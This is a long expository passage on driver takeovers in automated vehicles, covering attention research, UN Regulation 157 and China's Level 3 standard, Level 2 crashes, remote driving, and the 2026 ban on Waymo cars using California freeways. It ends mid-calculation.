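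In cars, the limits of attention are mainly a problem at Level 2. A Level 3 system sounds an alarm, as Bainbridge recommended, but her worry that the alarm could fail still applies. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* cites an experiment in which the automation switched off without warning, and 75% of drivers could not keep the car in its lane.

Bainbridge proposed automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. The equivalent in a car is the minimal risk manoeuvre. For failures that leave people only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that nobody should build the process. Otherwise, she recommended that operators practise in a simulator or control the process by hand for a short time in each shift.

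### Long automated drives

Experiments have tested part of this argument by varying how long people are passengers before they must drive. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, 30 people watched films during automated drives of 10 minutes, an hour and another 10 minutes, and took over after each one. They performed worse after the hour. The short drives before and after it make the result more convincing, because practice alone would have made the second takeover better than the first.

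Other results are less clear. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that found no overall difference in how well people performed after 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving, although they were slower to look at the road after 20. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues summarise simulator findings that people drive less well, respond later and avoid obstacles more aggressively after automation, and that longer automated periods seem to make these effects worse.

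*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used brain signals to detect a drop in attention after as little as 5 minutes of Level 2 driving. It also found that long drives cause mental fatigue at any level of automation. A detour that avoids two takeovers but adds half an hour to the trip could therefore leave the passenger more tired for the takeover at the end.

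These experiments study effects that develop over minutes or hours, while the loss of skill that Bainbridge described would take months or years. A tired driver can recover by taking a break, but someone who has barely driven for a year needs practice.

### Practice and loss of skill

Practice seems to help with the first takeover. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) reports that people who had practised in virtual reality with a steering wheel and pedals appeared to take over more smoothly than those who had not used such controls. But it adds that a skill becomes automatic only through frequent repetition, which is unlikely when critical takeovers are rare.

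*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people and found that those with previous experience of changing control had a notably lower risk of unsafe takeovers. The paper defines "unsafe" by a long response time, so the result does not show whether these people also steered and braked better.

*Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 people who had practised automated driving in the previous three months with 20 who had not. The situation was not urgent, since the car could have stayed behind slow traffic. Practice, gender and age each significantly affected how long people took to react. Younger men without practice had the slowest average, 10.8 seconds, and older women with practice had the fastest, 4.7 seconds. Each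 of these groups had only five people, and the two averages come from different versions of the system.

There is less evidence on whether drivers lose skill. *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports an online study in which people's initial skill mattered more than their later loss of skill. An online study cannot measure how someone handles a real car, but the result suggests that an experienced driver may keep an advantage for some time. The paper also draws on interviews with pilots for ways to prevent skill loss.

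People who rarely have to take over may still drive often. Someone whose car drives itself only on motorways still drives through town every day and keeps most ordinary driving skills, though not the habit of responding to a sudden request to take over. A planner that minimises manual driving time would leave people with less practice than one that avoids only sudden takeovers. The planner could also schedule practice, much as Bainbridge suggested for each shift, by having the person drive an easy stretch in daylight once a week.

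### When fewer takeovers mean less harm

Even if each takeover becomes more dangerous, fewer of them can still cause less harm in total. If N is the number of takeovers in a year and r is the average risk of a crash in each, the expected number of crashes is

N × r.

Reducing takeovers from N₀ to N₁ lowers this number as long as

r₁ / r₀ < N₀ / N₁,

where r₀ and r₁ are the risks before and after. Suppose better routes reduce a driver's takeovers from 100 a year to 20, and the risk was originally 1 in 10,000. The expected number of crashes falls unless lack of practice raises the risk to more than 5 in 10,000. If the risk merely doubles, the total still falls by 60%.

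None of the experiments in this section measured how the risk changes when months pass between takeovers, so the true increase is unknown. A fivefold rise would be large, but the calculation can fail with a much smaller one if the planner avoids the wrong takeovers. Suppose the 100 takeovers consist of two kinds:

| Kind of takeover | Number per year | Crash risk in each | Expected crashes per year |
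|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, on a quiet road | 90 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00009 |
| Sudden, in fog or dense traffic | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00100 |

Avoiding all 90 easy takeovers removes only 8% of the expected crashes. If the loss of practice then makes the 10 difficult ones 10% more dangerous, the driver can expect more crashes than before. Avoiding 5 of the difficult takeovers removes 46% of the expected crashes and leaves the driver with 95 takeovers a year for practice. A planner that minimises only the number of takeovers would still avoid the 90 easy ones.

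The extra distance also adds risk. If every kilometre is equally safe on both of the commuter's routes, the motorway detour reduces total risk only if an average takeover is more dangerous than about 11 km of ordinary travel, the distance the detour adds for each takeover it avoids.

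## Rules and experience with driver-supervised and conditionally automated cars

Researchers chose how much warning people got before they had to drive in the experiments, but on public roads the manufacturer chooses, within legal limits. For Level 3 cars, the main limits are in UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record. The regulation originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. A revision raised this to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

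### Takeovers under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations text calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and normally gives the person at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Those 10 seconds differ from the time budget in a typical simulator experiment, where an obstacle blocks the lane and a volunteer who does nothing hits it. Under Regulation 157, the car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which the system operates. If the passenger does nothing, the car should therefore stop, perhaps in a motorway lane, rather than hit the obstacle. The automation then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine.

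The car must ask the driver to take over while it still has room to stop if the event is planned, and as soon as it detects the problem if the event is unplanned. The regulation also requires enough time for a safe takeover but doesn't specify how many seconds. It lists roadworks as unplanned events but defines a planned event as a situation "known in advance", so roadworks already on the car's map would seem to count as planned. The car would then have to make its request earlier.

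During a request to take over, gripping the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the person is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The car checks this because people often touch the wheel before they are ready to drive. Someone who holds the wheel and steers or brakes firmly enough can still take over at once. The car may not then switch to a lower level of automation that keeps steering. It may only correct the steering with gradually decreasing force, while automatic emergency braking stays on.

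### Checking that the driver is available

A Level 3 car must also monitor the person in the driving seat. It must request a takeover if that person unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the person could drive, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls.

Suppose a passenger falls asleep just after giving the last two signs:

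1. After 30 seconds at the latest, the car must treat the passenger as unavailable and give a distinctive warning.
2. If the passenger does not react, the car must request a takeover at most 15 seconds later.
3. The minimal risk manoeuvre may begin 10 seconds after the request.

The car could therefore drive for 55 seconds with a sleeping passenger before it starts to brake. At 30 metres per second, that is 1,650 metres. A car that recognises closed eyes sooner may start the sequence earlier.

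These checks limit what a route planner can offer, because a passenger in such a car is not allowed to sleep even on a route with no difficult roads. The checks also cause takeovers unrelated to the road. For example, a passenger who unbuckles to reach a bag on the back seat triggers a takeover request even on the easiest motorway. If these takeovers happen at a steady rate per hour, a longer route will have slightly more of them.

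### China's mandatory standard

China will require similar monitoring from 1 July 2027, when its standard GB 44721-2026 for Level 3 and Level 4 cars and goods vehicles takes effect. The guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) gives 30 July 2026 as the date of issue, and the industry ministry announced the standard on 4 August. The business reporter 蔺 (2026) explains in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that a Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver can take over. The automation must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive person. Manufacturers must also tell users what the system can do, what its limits are and when their role changes.

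The standard includes requirements for when and how a car brings itself to safety. A draft from February 2026 was stricter about this than Regulation 157, which lets a car stop in its lane if it cannot reach a better place. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), the draft required the car to move to a place where it would not obstruct traffic if the driver did not respond. Under such a rule, a road with a hard shoulder would have an advantage that its takeover probability does not show.

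International rules are also expanding beyond lane keeping. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. A non-binding guide to these rules is still in draft. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the November version clarifies that a system may combine sensor data with other information, such as maps, while driving. That would include a map of places where the automation is likely to end.

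### What the rules require of a planner

Regulation 157 covers the driving system and does not require a car to choose an easy route. But the route planner usually holds the information about which exit the car will take, so it has to send this to the driving system in time. By the same calculation as in the first section, the car must request that the passenger take over about 200 metres before the exit at 60 km/h, 350 metres at 95 km/h and 520 metres at 130 km/h. These minimum distances leave no spare time for a passenger who is slow to react.

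The deadline also shortens the passenger's free time on every automated stretch. At 95 km/h, 2 km of motorway between two junctions takes 76 seconds. The request must come at least 13 seconds before the end, so the passenger has about a minute for anything else. A planner could treat such short stretches as manual driving, as people in Hecht's workshop wanted.

A planner can also choose where the car would stop if nobody responded. Suppose the hard shoulder ends at a bridge 1 km before the exit. A takeover request 350 metres before the exit would meet the deadline, but if the passenger didn't respond, the car would stop in its lane. Moving the request to 1.35 km before the exit would let the car stop on the shoulder, but a passenger who responds would drive about 40 seconds longer.

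### Which Level 3 cars people can buy

By late 2026, private buyers in Germany, the United States and China apparently had no new Level 3 car to choose from. Two German manufacturers had withdrawn theirs, and the Chinese cars were still on trial:

| Car | Where the automation works | Top automated speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 7 Series | German motorways | 60 km/h | BMW dropped the option from the 2026 model |
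| Mercedes S-Class and EQS | Motorways in Germany; also offered in the United States | 95 km/h in Germany | Mercedes has paused the programme |
| Arcfox Alpha S | Selected expressways in Beijing, in one lane | 80 km/h | Trial since December 2025 |
| Changan Deepal | Congested roads in Chongqing | 50 km/h | Trial since December 2025 |

BMW offered its system from March 2024 for €6,000. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW dropped it, citing limited customer benefit and low demand. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reports that the Mercedes system arrived in the United States in late 2023 and was the only one of its kind in personal cars there. S&P Global (2026) reports that the German systems switched off regularly and disappointed customers. Stellantis had already shelved its own programme in 2025.

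The low speed limits probably explain part of the disappointment. BMW's automation worked only in slow traffic, so a passenger presumably had to take over whenever a jam cleared. A route planner that maximised automated driving would have sent the car into traffic jams. Ten kilometres take 20 minutes at 30 km/h, but 5 minutes on a clear motorway at 120 km/h. Even if an automated minute is only 75% as burdensome as a minute of driving, as the European survey suggested for half-hour trips, the jam is still as burdensome as 15 minutes of driving.

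At 95 km/h, automated and manual driving are closer. A 40 km motorway stretch takes 25 minutes with the automation and 20 minutes for a person driving at 120 km/h. If each automated minute counts as 75% of a minute of driving, the 25 minutes count as 19, so the passenger gains almost nothing overall. Avoiding manual driving here means travelling more slowly over the same distance, so a planner that compares only kilometres would not account for the extra time.

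Both companies now offer faster systems that the driver has to supervise. BMW's works at up to 130 km/h on motorways and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It costs €1,450 in the iX3. Mercedes has replaced its Level 3 option with a Level 2 system intended for whole trips, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Because drivers have to supervise these systems on any road, a detour can't give them time to read, though an easier road may make supervision less tiring.

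### Seventy thousand kilometres without a takeover count

In the Chinese trials, the person in the driving seat may look away from the road but may not keep their eyes closed for long, unbuckle or leave the seat. The news site 环球网 (2025) reports that only the trial organisations may operate the cars, though the public can book rides. TechInsights (2026) describes the trials as tightly regulated tests rather than commercial launches.

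According to 李, in *自动驾驶出行图景加速“驶来”*, an executive at Deepal said in January 2026 that 46 cars had driven more than 70,000 km under automation in 19 days. That is about 80 km per car per day, or at least 1.6 hours at their top automated speed. The executive said that extreme weather, lost positioning signals and changing traffic could lead to unexpected takeovers, but gave no number.

Even a simple count of unexpected takeovers would be useful. If the cars had needed 10 in 70,000 km, the rate would be one per 7,000 km, with a 95% range from about one per 3,800 km to one per 14,600 km. That range would be narrow enough for a planner to judge whether such takeovers matter on a 20 km commute. BMW and Mercedes do not appear to have published takeover rates for their customers either.

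More data may come as sales resume. Huawei expects large-scale Level 3 sales in China in 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Huawei outlines Level 3-to-Level 4 autonomy rollout with 2026 low-speed pilots*. General Motors plans to extend its system to large petrol SUVs and pickups after the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, but Walford gives no date.

### Inattention in driver-supervised cars

There is far more experience with Level 2 cars. In the recordings of everyday driving that Wang and colleagues used, takeovers that the driver did not initiate happened about once every 70 minutes. That is more than twice as long as people can watch a process that rarely changes, which Bainbridge puts at half an hour.

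The US National Transportation Safety Board has found that Level 2 systems often fail to recognise certain situations, and that drivers who rely on them too much become distracted, which contributes to crashes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite these findings in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* and reconstruct two crashes that happened in China in 2022.

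In the first crash, the car was following its navigation route and moved onto a motorway exit ramp at 111 km/h without slowing. Its steering assistance switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before the crash. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. In the second crash, a car on an urban expressway approached roadworks marked by cones, signs and a lit work vehicle. The car was 250 metres away 10 seconds before the collision. The driver took over with 1.5 seconds left, again without having been warned.

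Li and colleagues attribute both crashes partly to overreliance. The first driver reacted 1.65 seconds after the steering assistance switched off, close to the predicted average of about 1.5 seconds for attentive Level 2 drivers. However, someone watching closely would probably have noticed earlier that the car was not slowing for the ramp.

The ramp is also an example of a planned event. The exit was on the car's planned route, so its planner had the location of the bend. A request 10 seconds before the steering assistance failed would have come about 310 metres earlier. This would have required a link between the navigation map and the warning system, but no new sensor.

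### Drivers asleep on easy roads

Recent news reports describe individual cases of more extreme inattention, but not how often it occurs. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) summarises an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted while the company's Full Self-Driving system was on. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026. NBC also found 13 citations that Californian police had issued to drivers.

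Tesla's manual states that the driver is responsible, and the car monitors the driver's eyes, head movements and steering. Some owners evade this monitoring with sunglasses, or by putting doll heads or photographs of themselves in front of the camera. One owner, who sleeps while the system drives, told NBC that the taboo had faded as the system improved. Bainbridge's argument applies here too, because drivers have less reason to watch a system that makes fewer errors.

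Some drivers in China have relied on the automation while they did something else. *太危险，男子高速打开“智驾”后睡着了！*, a broadcaster's report by 李 and 曹 (2026), describes two crashes on the Shanghai–Kunming expressway in Hunan province. One driver turned round to pick up a phone from the back seat, and the other bent down for a water bottle. Both cars drifted left into the central barrier, and police held the drivers fully responsible.

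On 1 October 2026, a motorist filmed another driver asleep on an expressway for about 3 minutes. Sounding the horn did not wake the driver, but the motorist thought that the car's braking in a traffic jam finally did. A Level 3 car under Regulation 157 would have given a first warning within 30 seconds of the last signs that the driver was available, and a takeover request within 45 seconds.

All three Chinese incidents happened on expressways, the kind of road that a planner would choose to reduce takeovers. This may only be because people use driver assistance most there. But if easy roads make drivers less attentive, a detour onto one could lower the takeover probability and still make each remaining takeover more dangerous. A planner for Level 2 cars would need estimates of both effects.

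A car can crash with its automation on even when the driver is attentive. Walford reports that a Tesla, reportedly with Full Self-Driving on, struck and killed a pedestrian on Interstate 80 in California. The report alone does not show whether a watchful driver could have prevented the crash.

### Half a second of warning

To see how much warning drivers get, Li and colleagues tested two production cars with Level 2 systems on a closed track in Chengdu. The cars entered right-hand bends at fixed speeds, with three runs for each combination. Sideways acceleration, which is the speed squared divided by the radius of the bend, gives a simple measure of difficulty and puts the results in order:

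| Radius and speed | Sideways acceleration | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m, 60 km/h | 1.1 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m, 90 km/h | 1.3 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m, 110 km/h | 1.9 m/s² | Stayed in lane, by 8 cm | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m, 120 km/h | 2.2 m/s² | Left lane, 0.48 s after warning | Stayed in lane |
| 250 m, 90 km/h | 2.5 m/s² | Left lane, 0.79 s after warning | Stayed in lane, by 20 cm |
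| 250 m, 120 km/h | 4.4 m/s² | Left lane, 0.42 s after warning | Left lane, 0.47 s after warning |

Neither car ever issued a takeover request. The warnings in the table are ordinary lane-departure warnings, and each car switched off its lane-keeping functions as soon as it gave one.

Half a second is too short for almost everyone to respond. The fastest group average in the experiments was 0.69 seconds. If the response times of attentive Level 2 drivers vary around their 1.5-second average as in the earlier example, only about 2% would respond within half a second. At 120 km/h, the car travels 17 metres in half a second.

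An attentive driver can see the bend and the car drifting towards the line, and so does not have to wait for the warning. The danger is to drivers who have come to rely on it. A continuous bend with a radius of 500 metres turns by 115 degrees per kilometre, which is within the range that López and colleagues consider most hazardous on country roads. A bend with a radius of 250 metres turns by 229 degrees per kilometre, just above that range.

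The order of the results is as useful to a planner as the warning times. Car A stayed in its lane at sideways accelerations up to 1.9 m/s² and left it from 2.2 m/s², while car B stayed in its lane up to 2.5 m/s². A planner could estimate sideways acceleration from the map and the expected speed, then compare it with the car's limit. Slowing from 120 to 90 km/h for a 1 km bend adds only 10 seconds, less than most detours. However, tests of two cars on one track are not enough to set a general limit, and banking, rain or faded markings could change it.

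The systems performed worse with obstacles. Each car approached eight arrangements of stationary vehicles, pedestrians or objects, seven of them at 60 km/h. Car A recognised five and stopped for two, while Car B recognised two and stopped for one. Neither recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. When the system did not respond, the test driver swerved with 2 seconds or less left before impact. A route planner can avoid published roadworks, which are certain to have cones, but it cannot predict where a box will fall.

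Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds for a takeover that requires braking and 1.87 seconds for one that requires steering. Both figures are calculated, not measured directly. The first is the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds plus 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when the test drivers took over from a system that had missed an obstacle. But those drivers had been told to wait that long. The second is the same 1.40 seconds plus 0.47 seconds, the shortest average warning in the bends, which the researchers consider dangerously short. Planners should not use 1.87 seconds as a safe time budget, because it is shorter than the average takeover time.

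The drivers in these tests were young, experienced and expecting trouble. When a car warned them of an obstacle but did not stop, they took over after 0.5 to 1.8 seconds. For safety reasons, the researchers did not test distracted or tired drivers.

### What public roads and simulators can each show

A simulator can test distracted drivers without endangering anyone, present the same bend, fog or stationary car to every volunteer, and record each near miss. But the volunteers know that a crash will not hurt them and that somebody is watching. They use the system for an hour or two, which is hardly long enough to form a habit. Simulator experiments would not have revealed, for example, that some owners put a doll's head in front of the driver-monitoring camera.

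Observations on public roads capture these habits and their real consequences, but usually not the distance driven. The 43 videos could come from a few reckless owners or from a common practice that few people film. A distance is available for Tesla's supervised system, which the Dutch authority approved in April 2026 after 1.6 million km of driving in Europe. Five more countries accepted the decision, but Popa reports that the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request.

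Without distances, a planner can easily draw the wrong conclusion about which roads are safe. Suppose a fleet has 40 crashes on motorways and 10 on country roads, all with the automation on. The motorways look worse. If the cars drove 200 million km on motorways and 10 million on country roads, the rates are 0.2 and 1 crash per million km, so the country roads are five times as dangerous. (The figures are invented.)

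The people in the records may also differ from future passengers. Some chose to pay €6,000 for the option, and the drivers in the Chinese trials came from the trial organisations. Police and news reports rarely include near misses, such as a driver waking just in time, although these matter as much to a planner as cases where the driver did not wake in time. This selection can make a rate too high or too low, so collecting more reports of the same kind would not correct it.

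The two kinds of evidence can be combined. If a fraction s of passengers are asleep when a request comes, and a fraction m of those awake respond too late, the share of requests that go unanswered in time is

s + (1 − s) × m,

assuming that nobody who is asleep wakes in time. The experiments suggest that m is about 2 in 1,000 for a 10-second budget. If 1 passenger in 1,000 is asleep, about 3 requests in 1,000 fail. If 1 in 50 is asleep, about 22 fail, and almost all of them involve sleep. Better measurements of takeover time would then make little difference, because only observation can supply s.

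Level 3 cars could provide that figure. Under Regulation 157, a driver can switch on the automation only if a data recorder is working, and the recorder must show how the driver and the system interacted. A manufacturer could count takeover requests and late responses on each road from these records, then divide by the distance driven under automation. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China's Supreme People's Court said in September 2026 that courts may order companies to hand over driving records when necessary to find the cause of a crash. Such orders will help explain individual crashes, but a planner also needs records of trips on which nothing went wrong.

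## Driverless services, where no passenger can take over

Suppose the commuter in the first section orders a driverless taxi. If the taxi cannot handle the roadworks on the direct road, it has to take the motorway, which is 16 km longer. If it is not allowed to use motorways, the company has to refuse the trip.

A planner for such a taxi first removes every road the car cannot drive by itself. Something may still go wrong on the remaining roads, and then the car either gets help from remote staff or makes a minimal risk manoeuvre. The planner can include this by adding

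p × D

to the travel time of each segment, where p is the chance that the car has to wait for help and D is the average delay. Suppose remote staff get the car moving within 2 minutes in 19 cases out of 20, and in the twentieth a crew needs 40 minutes to reach it. D is then 3.9 minutes, and the rare crew visits account for about half of it.

### Where the service runs

In California, a permit sets the limits of a driverless service. Under the California DMV's 2025 draft rules, each manufacturer names its operational design domain and certifies that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves in areas outside it. The draft rules would also let heavy trucks use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less only if those roads are part of the shortest route between a freeway and a depot or similar site.

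Until 21 November 2025, Waymo's permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. California then approved a larger area, but Waymo did not say when it would begin service there.

A gap in the service area removes a larger share of trips than of places, as with the zones cut off in Leeds. If starting points and destinations are independent, a service that covers 80% of places can offer only 64% of trips. The real loss is probably smaller because most trips are short.

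Emergency officials can also direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.7 km in that time, so one in the middle of a large area might not get out in time.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote staff can help in two ways. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, and the car continues to steer and brake. In remote driving, a person at a control station steers and brakes in real time. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, compare the two for driverless trucks that travel between freight depots, mostly by motorway:

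| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Interprets a sign, for example, or marks a path | Drives with a wheel and pedals |
| When help can begin | After the vehicle has stopped | While it is stopped or moving |
| Long stretch without lane markings | Difficult, because the automation must still drive | Possible |
| Data connection | Tolerates more delay and lower capacity | Needs a fast, steady link throughout |

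Hans and Walter argue that companies should choose between remote driving and remote assistance according to the situations their vehicles cannot handle. They think robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox chose remote assistance largely because it is easier to add to an existing system. They consider remote driving better at roadworks, because the remote driver can take over before the vehicle reaches the cones. With remote assistance, the vehicle has to stop first, which may disrupt traffic.

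Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, and the comparison is based on reasoning rather than measurements. The requirement that the car stop first is also stricter than the SAE definition of remote assistance, which mentions only advice in a situation the automation cannot manage. A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects a closure 200 metres ahead has about 14 seconds to reach it, and a quick answer might let it avoid stopping.

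The choice between remote driving and remote assistance affects which roads a route planner can use. Remote driving can add roads that the automation cannot handle, but a weak mobile network divides them into what Hans and Walter call "islands". Remote assistance works with a weaker connection but adds few roads, because the car must still be able to drive itself on them.

### Remote driving only where the car can stop safely

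If the connection fails while a remote driver is steering the car through roadworks, the remote driver loses control and the automation cannot take over, because the roadworks are outside its operational design domain. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the car could then hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

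Companies choose areas for remote driving mainly by network performance, but Brettin and colleagues think a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee. Suppose the connection fails once in 100 hours of use and each drive through the roadworks takes 3 minutes. The chance of a failure is 0.05% per drive, but a fleet that makes 1,000 such drives a day would lose contact with a car every other day on average.

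They therefore propose a different limit. A person may drive the car remotely only in conditions where a dedicated on-board system can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. This system does not need to be able to complete the trip, but it must take the surroundings into account. If the connection is lost, the car then makes a controlled stop. Poor coverage makes a road less attractive to a route planner, but a road where the car has no safe way to stop is ruled out for remote driving.

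Braking in a straight line is not always enough, because the car behind may not be able to stop in time. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers found it unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle behind, under their assumptions. For example, if two cars travel one second apart at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car must brake at 5.6 m/s² to avoid a collision when the first brakes at 4 m/s². If the first brakes at 8 m/s², the second would need almost 19 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can achieve.

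### California bars Waymo from its freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to The Verge, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), the industry had long expected freeways to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns. The commuter's motorway detour relies on the same expectation.

Waymo's driverless cars had trouble with roadworks on freeways. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused its freeway service, changed the software and resumed in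 late July.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off all the state's freeways. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo must show that its cars safely detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles before freeway operations can resume.

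Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume. It also paused freeway rides elsewhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The freeway problem had no final fix as of 28 November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*), and Planetizen still described the service as paused two days later.

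The accounts disagree on whether a software update had already failed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a federal notice that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. Either these are the three cars at Burlingame and the date of 5 November is wrong, or the order followed more incidents than the two the DMV described.

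Hale counts 11 entries in all, but to calculate the risk of entering a closure, a planner would also need to know how many closures the cars encountered. Total distance is a poor substitute because it includes driving before freeway service started in late 2025. A California State Assembly paper puts Waymo's total since 2023 at 61.5 million miles (99 million km).

The failures also came in groups, with seven cars failing on one day and three in one closure. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so a planner should not treat their risks as independent. After one car enters a closed lane, a fleet's planner could send all the others another way until someone has checked the road.

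### Longer trips by order of a regulator

Before the order, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, passengers had to select freeways in the app, which then determined whether a trip should use them. The state's order removed freeways from the map, regardless of passengers' preferences or the time saved. In the terms of the planning models, this replaced a weighted sum with a strict limit.

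The cars now run mainly on local roads and minor state highways. Walford reports that the app warned passengers of longer journeys, including to San Francisco's airport, and that longer local routes raise fares. Developments Today's *Freeway service paused across four markets*, about the May pause, says trips across the peninsula could take from 45 minutes to more than an hour on surface roads. These warnings and rough figures do not measure the order's effect.

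The Leeds simulation measured only the extra distance, but the extra time may be proportionally much larger. Travelling 20 kilometres takes 12 minutes on a freeway at 100 km/h and 30 minutes on local roads at 40 km/h.

Small delays add up across a fleet. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of those trips would have used a freeway and now take 15 minutes longer, passengers lose about 6,250 hours a week. That loss must be weighed against the danger to construction workers, who gain nothing from a faster taxi ride. A planner that compares only the passenger's time and inconvenience leaves out that danger, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the limit.

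The order may not reduce total risk, because the cars now spend more time among pedestrians and at junctions. Comparing the risks would require crash rates for the freeways and for the local roads that replace them. The order also makes new evidence harder to collect. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that it covers Waymo's permits for public service and for driverless testing. The company would therefore apparently need safety drivers to test a fix on the state's freeways.

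### Storms, floods and power cuts

A detour cannot help when the problem covers a whole city. In May 2026, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026). A person in a private car could have driven some of those trips, though not always safely.

Flooding had already led to a recall of the automated driving systems in 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety agency, says the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a faster road. Waymo changed the scope of its operations while it developed a remedy, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), so route planning served as a temporary repair.

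To judge reliability, a commuter would need to know the share of planned service hours lost in each city. A service that closes for three days a year is unavailable only 0.8% of the time, but those closures still matter to a commuter who has no other car.

Power cuts and storms can also overwhelm remote staff, because many cars need help at once. Half a million trips a week is about 3,000 an hour. If a city accounts for a tenth of these, and one trip in ten needs a minute of help, the work keeps half a person busy on average. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and every trip needs 10 minutes of help, the city needs 50 people. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions that Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco. California's 2026 rules include new standards for remote operations staff, according to the California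 DMV, but even well-trained staff can help only a limited number of cars at once.

### Is a stop safer than a takeover?

The main argument for removing passenger takeover is that a driverless taxi's safety does not depend on someone who may be asleep, slow to respond or unaware of the traffic. People who cannot drive, or who have been drinking, can also ride in it.

This argument depends on the car recognising its limits. In May, a Waymo carrying a passenger on Highway 101 drove through construction cones and then sped up, with police following (ABC7, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). The passenger noticed the danger but could not take over, and wrote in a post of having "felt utterly helpless" (quoted in Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). If a car fails to detect roadworks, nothing prompts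 it to stop or contact remote staff. A person at the wheel is a safeguard against such errors only if awake and alert.

When the car does recognise its limits, the comparison is simpler. Suppose that happens 1,000 times, and that 22 passengers in a Level 3 car fail to respond in time, as in the previous section's example with 1 in 50 asleep. The Level 3 car then has 978 takeovers and 22 automatic stops. A driverless car without remote help has 1,000 stops. If the average harm is S for a stop and T for a takeover, the driverless car does less harm when

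1,000 × S < 978 × T + 22 × S,

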